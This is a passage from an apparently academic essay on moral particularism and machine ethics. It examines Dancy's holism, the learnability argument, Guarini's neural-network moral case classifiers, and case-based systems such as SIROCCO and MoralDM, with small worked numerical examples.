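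According to Väyrynen, the debate has been moving towards this weaker claim and away from the bolder one that no moral principles are true. The weaker claim is harder to refute. A single true principle, perhaps that torturing people for fun is always wrong, would disprove the bolder claim, but the rest of morality might still have no principles behind it.

### Reasons that change direction

Dancy argues mainly from *holism about reasons*, the view that a feature which counts for an action in one case may count against it, or not at all, in another. In one of his non-moral examples, something looks red to me, which is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe that it is blue. Dancy denies that the appearance is still a weak reason to believe that it is red,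 outweighed by what I know about the drug.

Reasons for action often seem to work in the same way. Nate Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, repeats Dancy's example of a borrowed book. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it, but not if it turns out to be stolen. Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, describe what they call the particularists' leading example, in which a reason reverses completely. The fact that you would enjoy something is normally a reason for me to help you do it, but if you would enjoy humiliating somebody, your enjoyment makes the action worse.

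Dancy then asks why moral reasons should be the only ones that always count the same way. Nobody can confidently say which reasons are moral, so it would be odd if those reasons had a logic of their own.

If a feature's contribution depends on the rest of the case, any contributory standard on which it always counts the same way is false. Total standards are false too, because a further feature can always change the verdict. Dancy admits that a few features might happen to count the same way in every case. But moral competence can't consist in knowing those few, because most of the features a competent person responds to count differently in different cases.

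This is why holists reject the Andersons' "common sense" inference about actions that do better on a duty. (Whether GenEth could still represent a reversal by describing the features differently is another matter.)

One objection is that these examples show only that reasons can be outweighed. Perhaps having borrowed the book is still a slight reason to return it to the thief, but the owner's claim is much stronger. Väyrynen points out that examples alone cannot settle this, because we first need a way to distinguish a consideration that is outweighed from one that is no longer a reason at all. We cannot do that from a single verdict, but a series of verdicts might help, at least with reversals. For example, if people judge a cruel act to be worse the more the agent enjoys it, no fixed positive weight for enjoyment will explain their judgements.

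According to Cullity and Holton, Roger Crisp accepts that features like enjoyment vary in whether they count for or against an action, but thinks this is explained by features that do not vary. Doing what one enjoys is sometimes prudent and sometimes cruel, and cruelty always counts against an action. Dancy doubts that even virtues and vices always count the same way. Wiping the sweat from a torturer's brow may be considerate, but he thinks this is no reason to do it. I find Crisp's view more attractive than Dancy allows, but a program could use it only if a person or another system identified which acts are cruel.

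### Rules that list their own conditions

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that holism, even if it is true, doesn't rule out moral principles. A principle can specify when a feature counts and when it does not. Väyrynen's example is that having promised to do something is a reason to do it, unless the promise was given under deception or duress. Whether a promise counts as a reason varies from case to case, but the principle describing this variation has no exceptions. McKeever and Ridge think Kant's ethics already works like this. On their reading, the fact that an action would make someone happy counts in its favour when the happiness and the means to it are consistent with the categorical imperative, and otherwise doesn't count at all.

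Dancy has two replies. The first is that the list of conditions has no obvious end. A promise might fail to bind because it was a promise to do something immoral, or because someone extracted it by force, and he offers the stranger case of a person who promises not to keep her next three promises. The second is that even a complete list would, he thinks, no longer give us a reason, only a guarantee that there is a reason somewhere in the list. The fact that I promised counts in favour of my acting, but the fact that nobody forced me to promise does not. It is an *enabling condition*, something without which the promise would not be a reason.

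This distinction seems right, but it does little to show that morality cannot be codified. A rule with a clause about duress gives the same verdicts whether we call the absence of duress a reason or an enabling condition.

He also replies that if holism is true, principles of this kind would be "cosmic accidents". Nothing in the nature of reasons requires their variations to fit a finite list, so any fit would be luck, and morality could not depend on luck. McKeever and Ridge answer that whether the fit is an accident depends on what moral properties are. If being good simply is being a pleasure without malice, then it is no accident that pleasure contributes to goodness only in the absence of malice.

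So holism leaves open whether there are principles to find. The charge that any such principles would be accidental still matters to anyone who wants to learn from cases. An accidental regularity could fit every patient a nurse has seen and give her no reason to rely on it for the next one. But if moral regularities were all accidental, a nurse who works without principles would also have trouble learning from her patients.

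### What experience teaches a particularist

Dancy thinks that people do learn from experience, just as a mechanic who has worked on many engines is better at finding the next fault. They learn the range of differences that a feature can make. He compares this to knowing the word "and". Someone who thinks that "and" always joins two statements will be puzzled by "two and two make four", or by a parent who finds a child downstairs at midnight and asks, "And what do you think you are doing?" Competent speakers cope with all these uses, and Dancy doubts that they do so by comparing each one with a central use. In the same way, a person who has seen cruelty matter in several situations can recognise a new way in which it matters. When a feature has mattered before, she may conclude only that it might matter here and that she had better look.

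Nate Jackson finds Dancy's account of the role of cases too thin. For Dancy, past and imaginary cases serve as reminders, and an experienced person brings to each situation a checklist of features that could be important. Jackson's counterexample is the biblical story of Nathan and David. King David has taken another man's wife and arranged the husband's death. The prophet Nathan tells him about a rich man who took a poor man's only lamb, David condemns the rich man, and Nathan replies that David is that man. David already knew what he had done and presumably knew that such things were wrong. The story mainly changed how he saw his own conduct, rather than adding an item to his checklist.

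A more general difficulty is that a checklist only helps us decide where to look, while competent people also reach sensible conclusions about situations they have never met. Dancy once described the virtuous person as having a "contentless ability" to discern what matters when it matters. His critics asked what anyone could have learned if the ability has no content.

### The learnability objection

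Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith turned this worry into an argument in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000. They start from the role that descriptive information plays in moral judgement. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then we hear that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and judge it right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and go back to our first judgement. The argument itself can be set out in five steps:

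1. We learn the word "right" from a finite number of examples.
2. We then apply the word to new acts, and do so well enough to count as understanding it.
3. We do this on the basis of the acts' descriptive features, such as who promised what and how many people died.
4. If right acts had no descriptive pattern in common, the examples would give us no guidance about new acts.
5. So right acts share a descriptive pattern, which could in principle be stated.

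The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral way, which philosophers call *supervenience*. But supervenience alone would allow morality to resemble a telephone directory, where each name has a definite number but someone who has memorised a thousand entries still can't predict the next one. Moral learning is evidently different, since people who have learned from some cases can go on to judge new ones.

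Jackson, Pettit and Smith are prepared to accept holism, as Cullity and Holton note, so they allow that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another. They reject the further claim that no finite principle connects descriptions of acts with correct verdicts. The pattern they have in mind can be of any complexity, as long as it is more than a list of cases.

### Learners without rules

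Dancy had already replied to a charge of this kind in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). The charge was that because we acquire moral concepts from instances, the instances must be similar in ways that only a generalist can accept. He calls this inference unsound and suggests that artificial neural networks may help explain how we could learn right from wrong without rules. A network follows some rules, such as those for passing on signals and adjusting weights, but nobody gives it substantive rules about promises or harm.

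Paul Churchland, a philosopher who draws on neuroscience, takes a similar view of people. In *Rules* he argues that no biological creature could search its countless rules for the relevant ones and apply them in real time. He also compares moral knowledge with the skills of athletes, pianists and chess masters, and looks to neural network models for a better account of how we store and use that knowledge.

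On Churchland's account, moral knowledge consists of trained *prototypes*. The activity levels of a network's intermediate units locate each case as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Training moves the points until cases that deserve the same response lie close together. The typical case at the centre of such a cluster is the prototype, and the network classifies a new case by the cluster it falls into. Suppose a network has two intermediate units, with a prototype of lying at (0.9, 0.1) and one of tact at (0.2, 0.8). A new remark at (0.8, 0.3) is about 0.22 from the first and 0.78 from the second, so the network treats it as a lie. If you and I disagree about the remark, we probably place it near different prototypes, and each of us will try to show the other the resemblance we see.

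Dancy and Churchland agree that a competent judge need not apply rules, but their views fit together slightly awkwardly. Dancy denies that she needs a limited set of paradigm cases, and Churchland's prototypes look rather like paradigm cases. Even if she need not apply rules, her judgements may still have a pattern.

A very small network makes the point. Let e be 1 if somebody would enjoy an action and 0 otherwise, and let c be 1 if the action is cruel and 0 otherwise. An intermediate unit, h, switches on only when e + c is greater than 1.5, which means only when both are 1. The network then scores how much the enjoyment adds to the action as

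e − 2h.

Enjoyment of a harmless action scores 1, while enjoyment of a cruel one scores 1 − 2 = −1. Enjoyment can therefore count for or against an action, as holists say it can. The network contains no sentence about enjoyment or cruelty, but we can easily write one that describes what it does: enjoyment makes an action better unless the action is cruel, in which case it makes it worse.

Real networks are much harder to analyse. Those available to Dancy in 1999 were tiny by today's standards, whereas current language models have billions of weights and produce moral verdicts on situations described in ordinary prose. Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion on networks, but some of the dispute can be resolved without experiments.

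### Existing, being statable and being consulted

The argument from learnability can seem to establish three different claims: that right acts follow a pattern, that someone could state the pattern briefly enough to use it, and that a competent judge consults it. Much of the dispute comes from confusing these claims.

The argument gives good reason to think that a pattern exists, at least across the cases that people can learn to judge reliably. McKeever and Ridge defend a related conclusion, that moral skill is possible only if a finite number of considerations can serve as reasons and a finite number of conditions can switch them on or off in regular ways. Their critics reply that practical wisdom may be more modest than this and may fail in completely new circumstances. If so, the pattern might cover only the cases that people can judge competently, and some right acts might fall outside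 it.

McDowell says that pupils bring a shared sense of similarity to their examples. I don't think this means there is no pattern, because human brains are finite too and respond to the facts in some definite way. But we might only be able to describe the pattern by mentioning ourselves, as in "acts that people with this nature and upbringing would approve of". This would be a poor moral principle, since it would not explain why the acts are right. It would also be of little use to a program with a different inductive bias, which could learn from the same cases and judge new ones differently.

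The argument doesn't show that the pattern can be stated at a usable length. The formula for my little network fits on one line. A large network also has a formula, made up of all its weights and the instructions for combining them, but a nurse could not work through billions of numbers before going back to her patient. She also couldn't learn from them why she ought to try again. According to McKeever and Ridge, both sides generally agree that a principle has to explain the verdict and leave out irrelevant information, so a complete printout of the weights probably wouldn't count as one.

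This creates a problem for Dancy as well. Selim Berker argues that particularists are committed to the view that no finite formula describes how reasons combine into a verdict, but a trained network is such a formula. Dancy can use networks to show that learning does not require substantive rules. But if a network could match a competent person on every case, we would have a finite rule, though one that nobody could read, and codification would be difficult rather than impossible.

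It also does not follow that the learner consults the pattern. McKeever and Ridge observe that we can just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if grammar is governed by rules. A five-year-old can correct her little brother's grammar without being able to state the rule he has broken. Churchland's point about searching through rules in real time is therefore a good objection to one account of how people think, but it leaves open whether their judgements fit a rule that a linguist or an ethicist could discover from outside. Dancy's networks show that a learner can follow a pattern without consulting it, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith can accept this.

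Dancy thinks this is enough for people. According to the review of *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that we can rely on others to do mostly what is right without needing principles to predict what they are likely to do. The review imagines two well-behaved agents. Gerry is predictable because he accepts a set of principles, and Patty because she reliably assesses the reasons in each case. I would trust either of them. But people have long experience of agents like Patty and hardly any of machines like her, which is one reason to want a machine to be more like Gerry, as the Andersons do.

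## Guarini's networks and the middle position on moral standards

Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, tested Dancy's suggestion that neural networks could show how people learn right from wrong without principles. He trained networks on short moral cases, examined what had formed inside one of them, and came to think that general standards describe that network better than thoroughgoing particularism does. In *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics*, Guarini (2011) gives two reasons for doing machine ethics: to build machines that can deal with people, and to understand how people reason about ethics. His own reason is the second, so he did not intend his networks to advise nurses.

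He is especially interested in analogy. In ethics and law, people often argue from a case they agree on to one they don't, without stating a rule that covers both. Guarini recounts in *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013) that Scott Brewer, who writes on legal reasoning, used the word "mystics" for theorists who deny that such arguments contain a deductive step. Guarini thinks a network can remove the mystery. It represents each case as a point, as in Churchland's account of prototypes, and the distances between points can measure how similar the cases are.

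### Classifying and reclassifying

Guarini published his first results in 2006. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes an introductory experiment with 22 training cases and 38 further cases. One training case, in which Jack kills Jill and saves innocent lives, is labelled "permissible". Another, in which he kills her and makes a lot of money, is labelled "impermissible". The network classified the further cases relatively well, but it was sensitive to who did what. Unless Jack and Jill did exactly the same things in the training set, with the same verdicts, it could acquire a bias for or against one sex. So whoever wrote the training cases had to know beforehand that the killer's sex is irrelevant and write the cases in matching pairs.

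Guarini also wanted to know whether a network could revise its verdicts for a reason. People often do this by considering *contrast cases*, which differ from the original case in one respect. Suppose someone thinks that Jill may let Jack die to free herself from a burden that others have forced on her, but may not kill him for the same purpose. Since the cases differ only in the action, this person has to explain why killing and letting die deserve opposite verdicts here, or revise one of them.

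The early simulations suggested that networks might manage non-trivial classification, but that reclassification was more of a problem. Wallach reports that the network could neither derive a principle nor give a rationale for its verdicts, and that Guarini considers this ability essential for more developed artificial moral agents. The difficulty isn't surprising, because a classifier takes in one case and returns one verdict, whereas reclassification requires comparing two cases and judging whether the difference between them matters. Saying which difference matters is close to stating a contributory standard. This may help explain why Guarini thought particularists had some legitimate insights but suspected that they underestimate certain kinds of principle.

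### The Moral Case Classifier

His later network, the Moral Case Classifier, has 57 units. Eight input units receive each phrase as a row of numbers, 24 hidden units process it, and one output unit produces a verdict, with a target of 1 for a permissible action and −1 for an impermissible one. The other 24 are context units, which store a copy of the hidden units' values after each phrase and feed it back with the next one. The network therefore still has a trace of "Jill" when it receives "kills". Guarini could not get it to train reliably with fewer than 24 hidden units.

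Every case has the same form. Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, and the description may add one or more of six motives and eight consequences. The whole vocabulary is 18 phrases. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, gives three sample cases with their labels:

- Jill kills Jack to make money: impermissible.
- Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge: impermissible.
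- Jill kills Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent, and saves many innocent lives: permissible.

The network had 59 training cases and 267 test cases. Neither of the two 2013 papers gives an overall accuracy for the test cases, but one gives counts for two groups. In 33 test cases somebody kills and gains freedom from an imposed burden, and the network classified them all as impermissible. In another 33 somebody allows a death and gains the same freedom, and it classified them all as permissible. It had learned these verdicts from only four training cases of each kind. The two groups make up about a quarter of the test set, so the result is encouraging but partial. The test cases also recombine phrases from the training cases, which makes them much easier than situations with unforeseen features.

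How Guarini presented the verdicts during training made a large difference to whether and how quickly the networks learned. In what he calls *straight training*, the target output stays at zero until the network has received the whole case. In *subcase training*, the network has to classify the case while it is still coming in. For instance, if Jill kills Jack in self-defence and saves many innocent lives, the target output can already be a verdict once the network has received "in self-defence". Guarini could train some networks only with the subcase method, and where both methods worked, subcase training was always faster.

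The likely reason is that subcase training gives the network much more information. With straight training, the network receives one informative correction at the end of a case, with no indication of which earlier phrase was responsible. Subcase training provides verdicts before and after a new phrase, so the network can learn from the difference. This is a good way to train it, but it affects what Guarini later finds inside the network, because a series of verdicts on partial cases comes close to specifying what each phrase contributes.

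Receiving a case phrase by phrase also has a drawback. The same facts in a different order may lead to a different verdict, and the order usually shouldn't affect a competent judge. Guarini and Benko (2016), in *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence*, compare a network that has these order effects with one that doesn't. The network with order effects had advantages in learning and handled noise better, so they suggest that the mechanism that produces an undesirable effect may also produce highly desirable ones.

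### Killing to be free of a burden

The most interesting result concerns a case that Guarini modelled on an argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In her example, music lovers kidnap you and connect you to a violinist who needs the use of your kidneys to stay alive. Thomson argues that you may disconnect yourself, although he will die. She compares this to ending a pregnancy that resulted from rape, where force has also made one life dependent on another, and concludes that abortion is permissible there too. Some people object that disconnecting the violinist only allows him to die, while abortion kills.

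Guarini trained the network to agree with the objectors that it is permissible to allow someone to die and thereby gain freedom from an imposed burden, but impermissible to kill someone with the same result. He then examined a case he calls C, in which Jill kills Jack, who stands for the fetus, to gain freedom from an imposed burden, and avoids both nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy.

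The network classified C as impermissible, as Guarini had trained it to do. Its 24 hidden units give each case a position in a space of 24 dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, so he used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the one with the most remaining variation, and so on. He drew all 326 cases as coloured cones whose position, size, orientation and colours show 14 of these components. On the first component, all the permissible cases lie on one side of zero and all the impermissible ones, including C, lie on the other.

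Guarini also measured how far C lies from each group as a whole, using *Mahalanobis distance*. This takes into account how spread out a group is. On a line, it is the distance from the group's mean divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the permissible cases have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, and the impermissible ones a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. A case at 7 is nearer to the impermissible mean in the ordinary sense, since 3 is less than 7. But its Mahalanobis distances are 7/4 = 1.75 from the permissible group and 3/1 = 3 from the impermissible one, so by this measure it belongs with the permissible cases. In more dimensions the formula is

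D = √[(x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)],

where x is the case, m the mean of the group, and S the group's covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together.

By this measure C lies nearer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network classifies it as impermissible. Guarini compares this with a person who condemns abortion after rape, hears the violinist argument, is surprised by its force and changes her mind. Her earlier views need not have been contradictory, but if she admits that the two cases are similar in the ways that matter and still judges them differently, she should explain why. The network does not reconsider its classifications in this way. Guarini suggests that another system could use the distances to detect that C may be misclassified, which would provide some of what the 2006 networks lacked for reclassifying cases.

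He attributes the mismatch to the network's two sets of weights, one leading to the hidden units and the other leading from them to the output. He proposes that freedom from the burden outweighs the killing at the hidden units, but that the killing outweighs the freedom at the output, even though each feature counts in the same direction at both stages.

A simpler explanation is that the output unit and Mahalanobis distance use the space differently. The output unit adds up the values of the hidden units using one fixed set of weights, so it responds to differences along only one direction. Mahalanobis distance takes all directions into account and counts more points as near a widely scattered group. The two can therefore disagree about C even if nothing is weighed twice, much as a town can lie north of a border and still be closer to most of the southern cities. Guarini accepts that another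 distance measure might give different results, and he knows of no empirical work on which one fits people's judgements of moral similarity.

### What happens when the action is blank

Guarini's larger claim is that particular features push the network's verdicts in particular directions. He supports it with two tests. The network had never trained on a case that said only that Jack kills Jill, or the reverse, but when he entered such cases the output was "impermissible". He then replaced the action with a row of numbers that the network had never met, a kind of blank, and added that freedom from an imposed burden results. This time the output was "permissible". So killing seems to count against an action and freedom from the burden in its favour. (In one passage Guarini writes as though freedom also won when the two occur together, which conflicts with the outputs he reports elsewhere.)

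A holist could reply that features which count separately when they occur alone may still fuse when they occur together, so that killing-to-be-free, for example, might count against the action as one indivisible whole. Guarini answers by pointing to the arrangement of the cases. In general, killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents each move a case towards the impermissible end of the first component, while self-defence, freedom from a burden and the relief of extreme suffering move it the other way. On the fifth component, permissible cases score high if they involve freedom from a burden or saving many innocents, and higher still if they involve both. This order would be hard to explain if each combination were an indivisible whole. He cannot explain it by the frequency of the cases either, because freedom from the burden occurs equally often with each verdict.

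He concludes that the network contains *implicit contributory standards*. No unit stores the sentence "killing counts against an action", but the weights have the same effect as if one did. The arrangement of the cases is good evidence for this. The blank test is weaker evidence, because an unfamiliar row of numbers is still an input, and the network's response to it may have nothing to do with the absence of an action.

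### Amplifiers, attenuators and surveyable standards

A contributory standard can be strong or weak. In the strong version, a feature always counts in the same direction and by the same amount, so we could reach a verdict by adding the features up. In the weak version, which Guarini prefers, only the direction is constant. An *amplifier* increases how much another feature counts, and an *attenuator* reduces it. Planning a killing in detail makes it worse if the planner is a bank robber. In a just war of self-defence, planning may make killing less bad by keeping it within the laws of war. The same feature can therefore be an amplifier in one setting and an attenuator in another, while killing itself still counts against the action in both.

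Guarini also keeps Dancy's enabling conditions. Their opposites, *disablers*, stop a feature from counting at all. For example, if circumstances beyond your control prevent you from keeping a promise, having promised no longer counts against breaking it.

Guarini calls a standard or a list of conditions *surveyable* if it is short enough for a person to use as a premise when working out what to do. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini (2010) suspects that even a principle that filled one encyclopaedia volume would be too long. A computer might make good use of a much longer rule. He counts the Andersons' principle about refused treatments as surveyable, but notes that its domain is very limited.

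A weak standard can still hold even if its list of amplifiers and attenuators is endless, since these never change its direction. An endless list of disablers is more damaging, because we could then say only that promises sometimes count and sometimes do not, which would not help us decide how to act.

A short standard can also depend on a great deal of moral judgement. In one of Guarini's examples, Habib may promise to take Jasmine to a parade because he is her father, but a stranger may not do so without asking her parents. A standard can handle both cases by covering only promises that one was entitled to make, but then someone has to judge who was entitled. Guarini doubts that anyone could write a usable version of this condition in purely non-moral terms. A program given such a standard would still need a person for the hardest part, which is judging who was entitled to promise.

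### Between atoms and wholes

Guarini arranges views about reasons on a scale according to how much a feature's contribution depends on the rest of the case. Atomism is at one end and holds that the contribution depends on nothing else. Views that allow for amplifiers and attenuators, or for disablers, are further along the scale. Beyond them are the three kinds of holism he distinguishes.

On what Guarini calls ultra holism, the parts of a case make no contributions of their own. He objects that no case could then be more similar to one case than to another, so knowing two cases would not help with a third. Extreme holism lets features count for or against an action, but only within a particular case, with no tendency to count the same way in the next. A learner that followed this view would be a huge lookup table, much like the telephone directory in the argument from learnability. A talk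 abstract from IPM, a research institute in Tehran, similarly argues that the more radical forms of particularism are a problem for neural networks as well as for programs with explicit rules.

Dancy holds neither of these views. In his moderate holism, features have a default direction, which other features can cancel or reverse. He thinks a feature needs explaining only when it departs from its default. Guarini replies with three contrasting cases in which a large man has accidentally blocked the only exit from a cave, trapping other people inside. In the first, they can escape only by killing him. In the second, they have to wound him gravely but not fatally. In the third, they only have to ask him to exert himself a little. In all three, they do what is necessary and everyone else gets out.

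Killing the man seems more like wounding him than like asking him to move. If saving the others cancelled the moral weight of killing, nothing would count against killing him, just as nothing counts against asking him to move, and the similarity to wounding would be unexplained. So killing still counts against the action, even if the lives saved outweigh it. Many people need this explained to them, but on Dancy's test a feature that keeps its default direction needs no explanation.

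This is a good objection to Dancy's test, but it doesn't establish a standard about killing. It shows at most that killing still counts against an act in the cave case. A moderate holist can agree and say that in some other case killing doesn't count against the act, or even counts in its favor. No single set of contrast cases can rule that out.

Guarini is most interested in a middle position that goes beyond the surveyable standards. In this position, we could show mathematically that some features have strong tendencies to count in particular directions and that nobody could learn to judge cases without such tendencies, but no surveyable list could state all their exceptions. Moral competence would then require something general, as generalists claim, but we could not put it into usable words, as particularists claim. Guarini presents this as a possibility and has not shown that moral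 reasoning works this way. He sees no reason to think that his own small network does.

### Where the labels came from

All this evidence comes from a network that learned to reproduce someone's verdicts. Guarini says he designed the violinist and pregnancy cases to "mimic how some see" them and trained the network accordingly. Neither 2013 paper names any judges or describes a procedure for collecting verdicts, so he seems to have stipulated the labels. That would be acceptable for his purpose, since he takes no side on abortion or any other practical question.

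But if the labeller considered self-defence a justification and revenge an aggravation, the labels would vary with these features, and so would the output of any learner that reproduced the labels. Guarini would then find contributory standards in the network because the labeller had used them to label the cases.

The published verdicts fit this suspicion well. Suppose killing has a weight of −8, allowing to die −1, and revenge or making money −2. Each phrase about freedom counts +2, and self-defence, defending the innocent and saving many innocent lives count +9 each. An action is classed as permissible if its weights add up to more than zero.

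| Case | Total | Verdict in Guarini's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Kills to make money | −10 | impermissible |
| Allows to die out of revenge | −3 | impermissible |
| Kills in self-defence and to defend the innocent, saves many innocents | +19 | permissible |
| Allows to die, gains freedom from a burden | +1 | permissible |
| Kills, gains freedom from a burden | −6 | impermissible |
| Case C, with three phrases about freedom | −2 | impermissible |
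| Kills, with no motive or consequence | −8 | impermissible |
| Blank action, gains freedom from a burden | +2 | permissible |

These weights are invented, and the full set of 326 cases might not fit them. But a labeller who only added up fixed amounts for each feature could have produced every verdict in the table. Judging cases this way fits the strong conception of contributory standards, the most atomistic view on Guarini's scale. So we can't tell from these verdicts whether features interact at all, let alone in the complicated ways he describes. He acknowledges that he has not analysed the network enough to know whether any of its features amplify or attenuate others.

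Subcase training adds to the problem, because it can supply verdicts before and after a feature is added. Even C's odd position seems to come from the labels. Guarini attributes it to the network's training on many cases in which Jill or Jack gains freedom or privacy, many of which were labelled "permissible".

In Guarini's defence, the network never received any standards or any information about which cases are similar. It formed its arrangement of cases while learning something else. It therefore illustrates how a learner can follow a general pattern without consulting it, but it is not evidence that moral reasons keep their direction from case to case. Such evidence would require verdicts on cases where holists expect reversals, given by people who were not thinking in terms of fixed contributions, preferably including some convinced particularists. Today's language models are not restricted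 to 18 phrases, but any structure found inside them could likewise come from the judgements in their training data.

### A feature that changes direction

A network's success is not by itself evidence that the reasons behind the labels are constant, as it would be if networks could learn only features that always count in the same direction. The small network for enjoyment and cruelty already contained a reversal, and networks can also learn reversals from labelled cases. Suppose a nurse knows a patient's diagnosis and normally ought to tell the patient.

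| Nurse tells her | Patient has asked not to know | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | impermissible |
| yes | no | permissible |
| no | yes | permissible |
| yes | yes | impermissible |

The nurse's telling her is permissible if she has not asked not to know, and impermissible if she has. The reverse holds for not telling her. No fixed weights can reproduce this pattern. Let t be the weight of telling, a the weight of her having asked not to know, and k a constant, with a positive total meaning "permissible". The two permissible cases require k + t > 0 and k + a > 0, so 2k + t + a must be positive. The two impermissible cases require k < 0 and k + t + a < 0, so the same sum must be negative.

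Two hidden units solve the problem. Write 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". One unit, g, switches on if at least one of the answers is "yes", and the other, h, only if both are. The output is

g − 2h − 0.5.

In the order of the table, the results are −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, which give the right verdicts. The pattern is called "exclusive or", and researchers have trained networks on it since the 1980s.

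If we test this network as Guarini tested his, by entering one feature without the other, it classifies telling the patient as permissible. We might then conclude that the network contains a standard in favour of telling, and miss that telling counts against permissibility in half the cases.

Guarini has a partial answer, because he recognises the risk of testing features in isolation. Dancy had objected that it makes no sense to ask how a promise counts apart from everything else that is relevant, since whether it counts at all depends on other facts. Guarini therefore proposes removing only the other contributing features and leaving the enabling and disabling conditions in place. Here that would give the surveyable standard that telling the patient counts in favour of an action unless she has asked not to know.

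But he admits that this test works only if no feature is both a contributor and a disabler of other contributors. The patient's request is both, because it makes silence permissible when silence would otherwise be wrong, and it turns telling her from right to wrong. Requests, promises and consent often work like this, so the test could fail in many cases.

A researcher could also avoid the reversal by describing the case differently. If the network's only input feature were whether the nurse does what the patient wants, that feature would count in favour in all four rows, and one positive weight would be enough. The researcher's choice of input would then have determined whether the network contains a constant standard.

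## The view that past cases should stay in use beside the principles

Once GenEth has learned a principle, it applies only that principle to new cases, although it can trace each clause to the case it came from. Guarini's network keeps only its weights after training. Those in an older tradition keep using past cases because they believe people learn what a principle such as respect for autonomy requires by looking at how others have applied it.

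### Casuistry

*Casuistry* is a method of resolving a doubtful case by comparing it with clear ones. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), drawing on their work in the 1970s for a United States commission on the ethics of research with human subjects. The commissioners had very different religious and professional backgrounds. They could usually agree on whether a particular kind of experiment was acceptable, but gave conflicting reasons when they had to name the principles behind their verdicts. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that the commissioners were more certain about the cases than about any principle, so their certainty could hardly have come from the principles.

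A casuist starts from a paradigm, a case so clear that a simple maxim settles it. For the maxim "accept a competent patient's refusal", the paradigm might be the man whose long-standing religious belief forbids him to take an antibiotic. The casuist then changes the circumstances a little at a time: perhaps the patient adopted the belief only last week, or is in severe pain, or could infect his children. At some point, which nobody has to specify beforehand, he looks more like the patient who confused two drugs, and the maxim no longer settles the matter.

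Casuistry had a bad name for three centuries, largely because Blaise Pascal's *Provincial Letters* (1656–57) ridiculed Jesuit casuists for excusing almost any sin. His complaint still has some force, because whoever chooses the paradigm case can often determine the verdict. Jonsen and Toulmin regard this as an abuse of the method, but only the casuist's good judgement prevents it, and a program needs a more definite way to find the right comparison.

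### An engineering board and its code

Bruce McLaren built such a program, SIROCCO, and described it in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (2003). It works with the code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States. Under the code, engineers must put public safety first and also keep their clients' information confidential. A board of the society publishes opinions on how the code applies to particular cases.

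In one of these cases, tenants are suing their building's owner over defects, and the owner's lawyer hires an engineer to inspect it. The engineer finds structural faults that are not part of the lawsuit and put the tenants in immediate danger. The lawyer tells him to keep this confidential, and he does. The board held that he had acted unethically. Its opinion links the abstract words "public safety" to particular facts: the engineer knew of the danger, the tenants did not, and he kept quiet because a client's lawyer told him to.

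McLaren thinks principles this abstract cannot be defined *intensionally*, by conditions from which one could deduce how they apply. The board's opinions instead define them *extensionally*, by their instances. SIROCCO uses roughly two hundred of these opinions. A user describes a new case in a restricted language that records who did what and in which order. The program first looks for past cases with similar kinds of facts, then tries to match the people and sequence of events in the most promising ones to those in the new case. It lists provisions and past cases that may be relevant and leaves the verdict to the user.

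To evaluate SIROCCO, McLaren compared its suggestions for further cases with the provisions and precedents that the board had cited in deciding them. SIROCCO did better than a version of itself without the links between provisions and facts, and better than a program that searched the full text of the opinions. Past applications therefore help to find the considerations that matter in a new case. The test did not address the harder question of whether they also help to weigh those considerations.

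*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a similar point about current AI models. A model told to be just and fair has only the rough sense those words have in its training data. If it is also given a set of precedents, it can refine that sense by looking at how people have decided cases, much as a lawyer who knows what a statute's words mean still reads the case law.

### Two ways to use a bomb

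A program that keeps its past cases has to find the right one when it needs it. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, tested whether it is better to search the cases themselves or generalisations formed from them. They used four pairs of easily confused dilemmas from a psychological experiment. In both dilemmas of one pair, a bomb in a restaurant is about to kill nine guests. In one dilemma, someone could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest. In the other, someone could throw one guest onto the bomb. Participants generally accepted throwing the bomb but not throwing the guest.

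Blass and Forbus treated the majority's answers as correct and explained them by the principle of double effect. Under this principle, a harm may be permissible as a side effect of preventing a greater harm, but not as the means of preventing it. For each of the eight dilemmas, therefore, three of the others called for the same kind of answer and four, including its near-twin, did not.

Their program, which extends an earlier one called MoralDM, represents a dilemma as a structure of related facts and looks for a past dilemma with a matching structure. If throwing the bomb was the right choice in the old dilemma, the program infers that the corresponding action is right in the new one. To form a generalisation, it merges cases that are similar enough, replaces the bomb or the trolley with an abstract object, and records how often each fact occurred. Later comparisons ignore the rare facts.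 The generalisation works somewhat like a rule, but nobody has to write it in "if … then" form.

Blass and Forbus tested each dilemma with all 127 possible libraries of cases drawn from the other seven. With up to four cases in the library, it made no significant difference whether the program searched generalisations, stored cases or both. With five to seven cases, searching only generalisations was more accurate than either alternative. It was also faster and required a second search in 25% of trials, compared with 35% for searching only stored cases.

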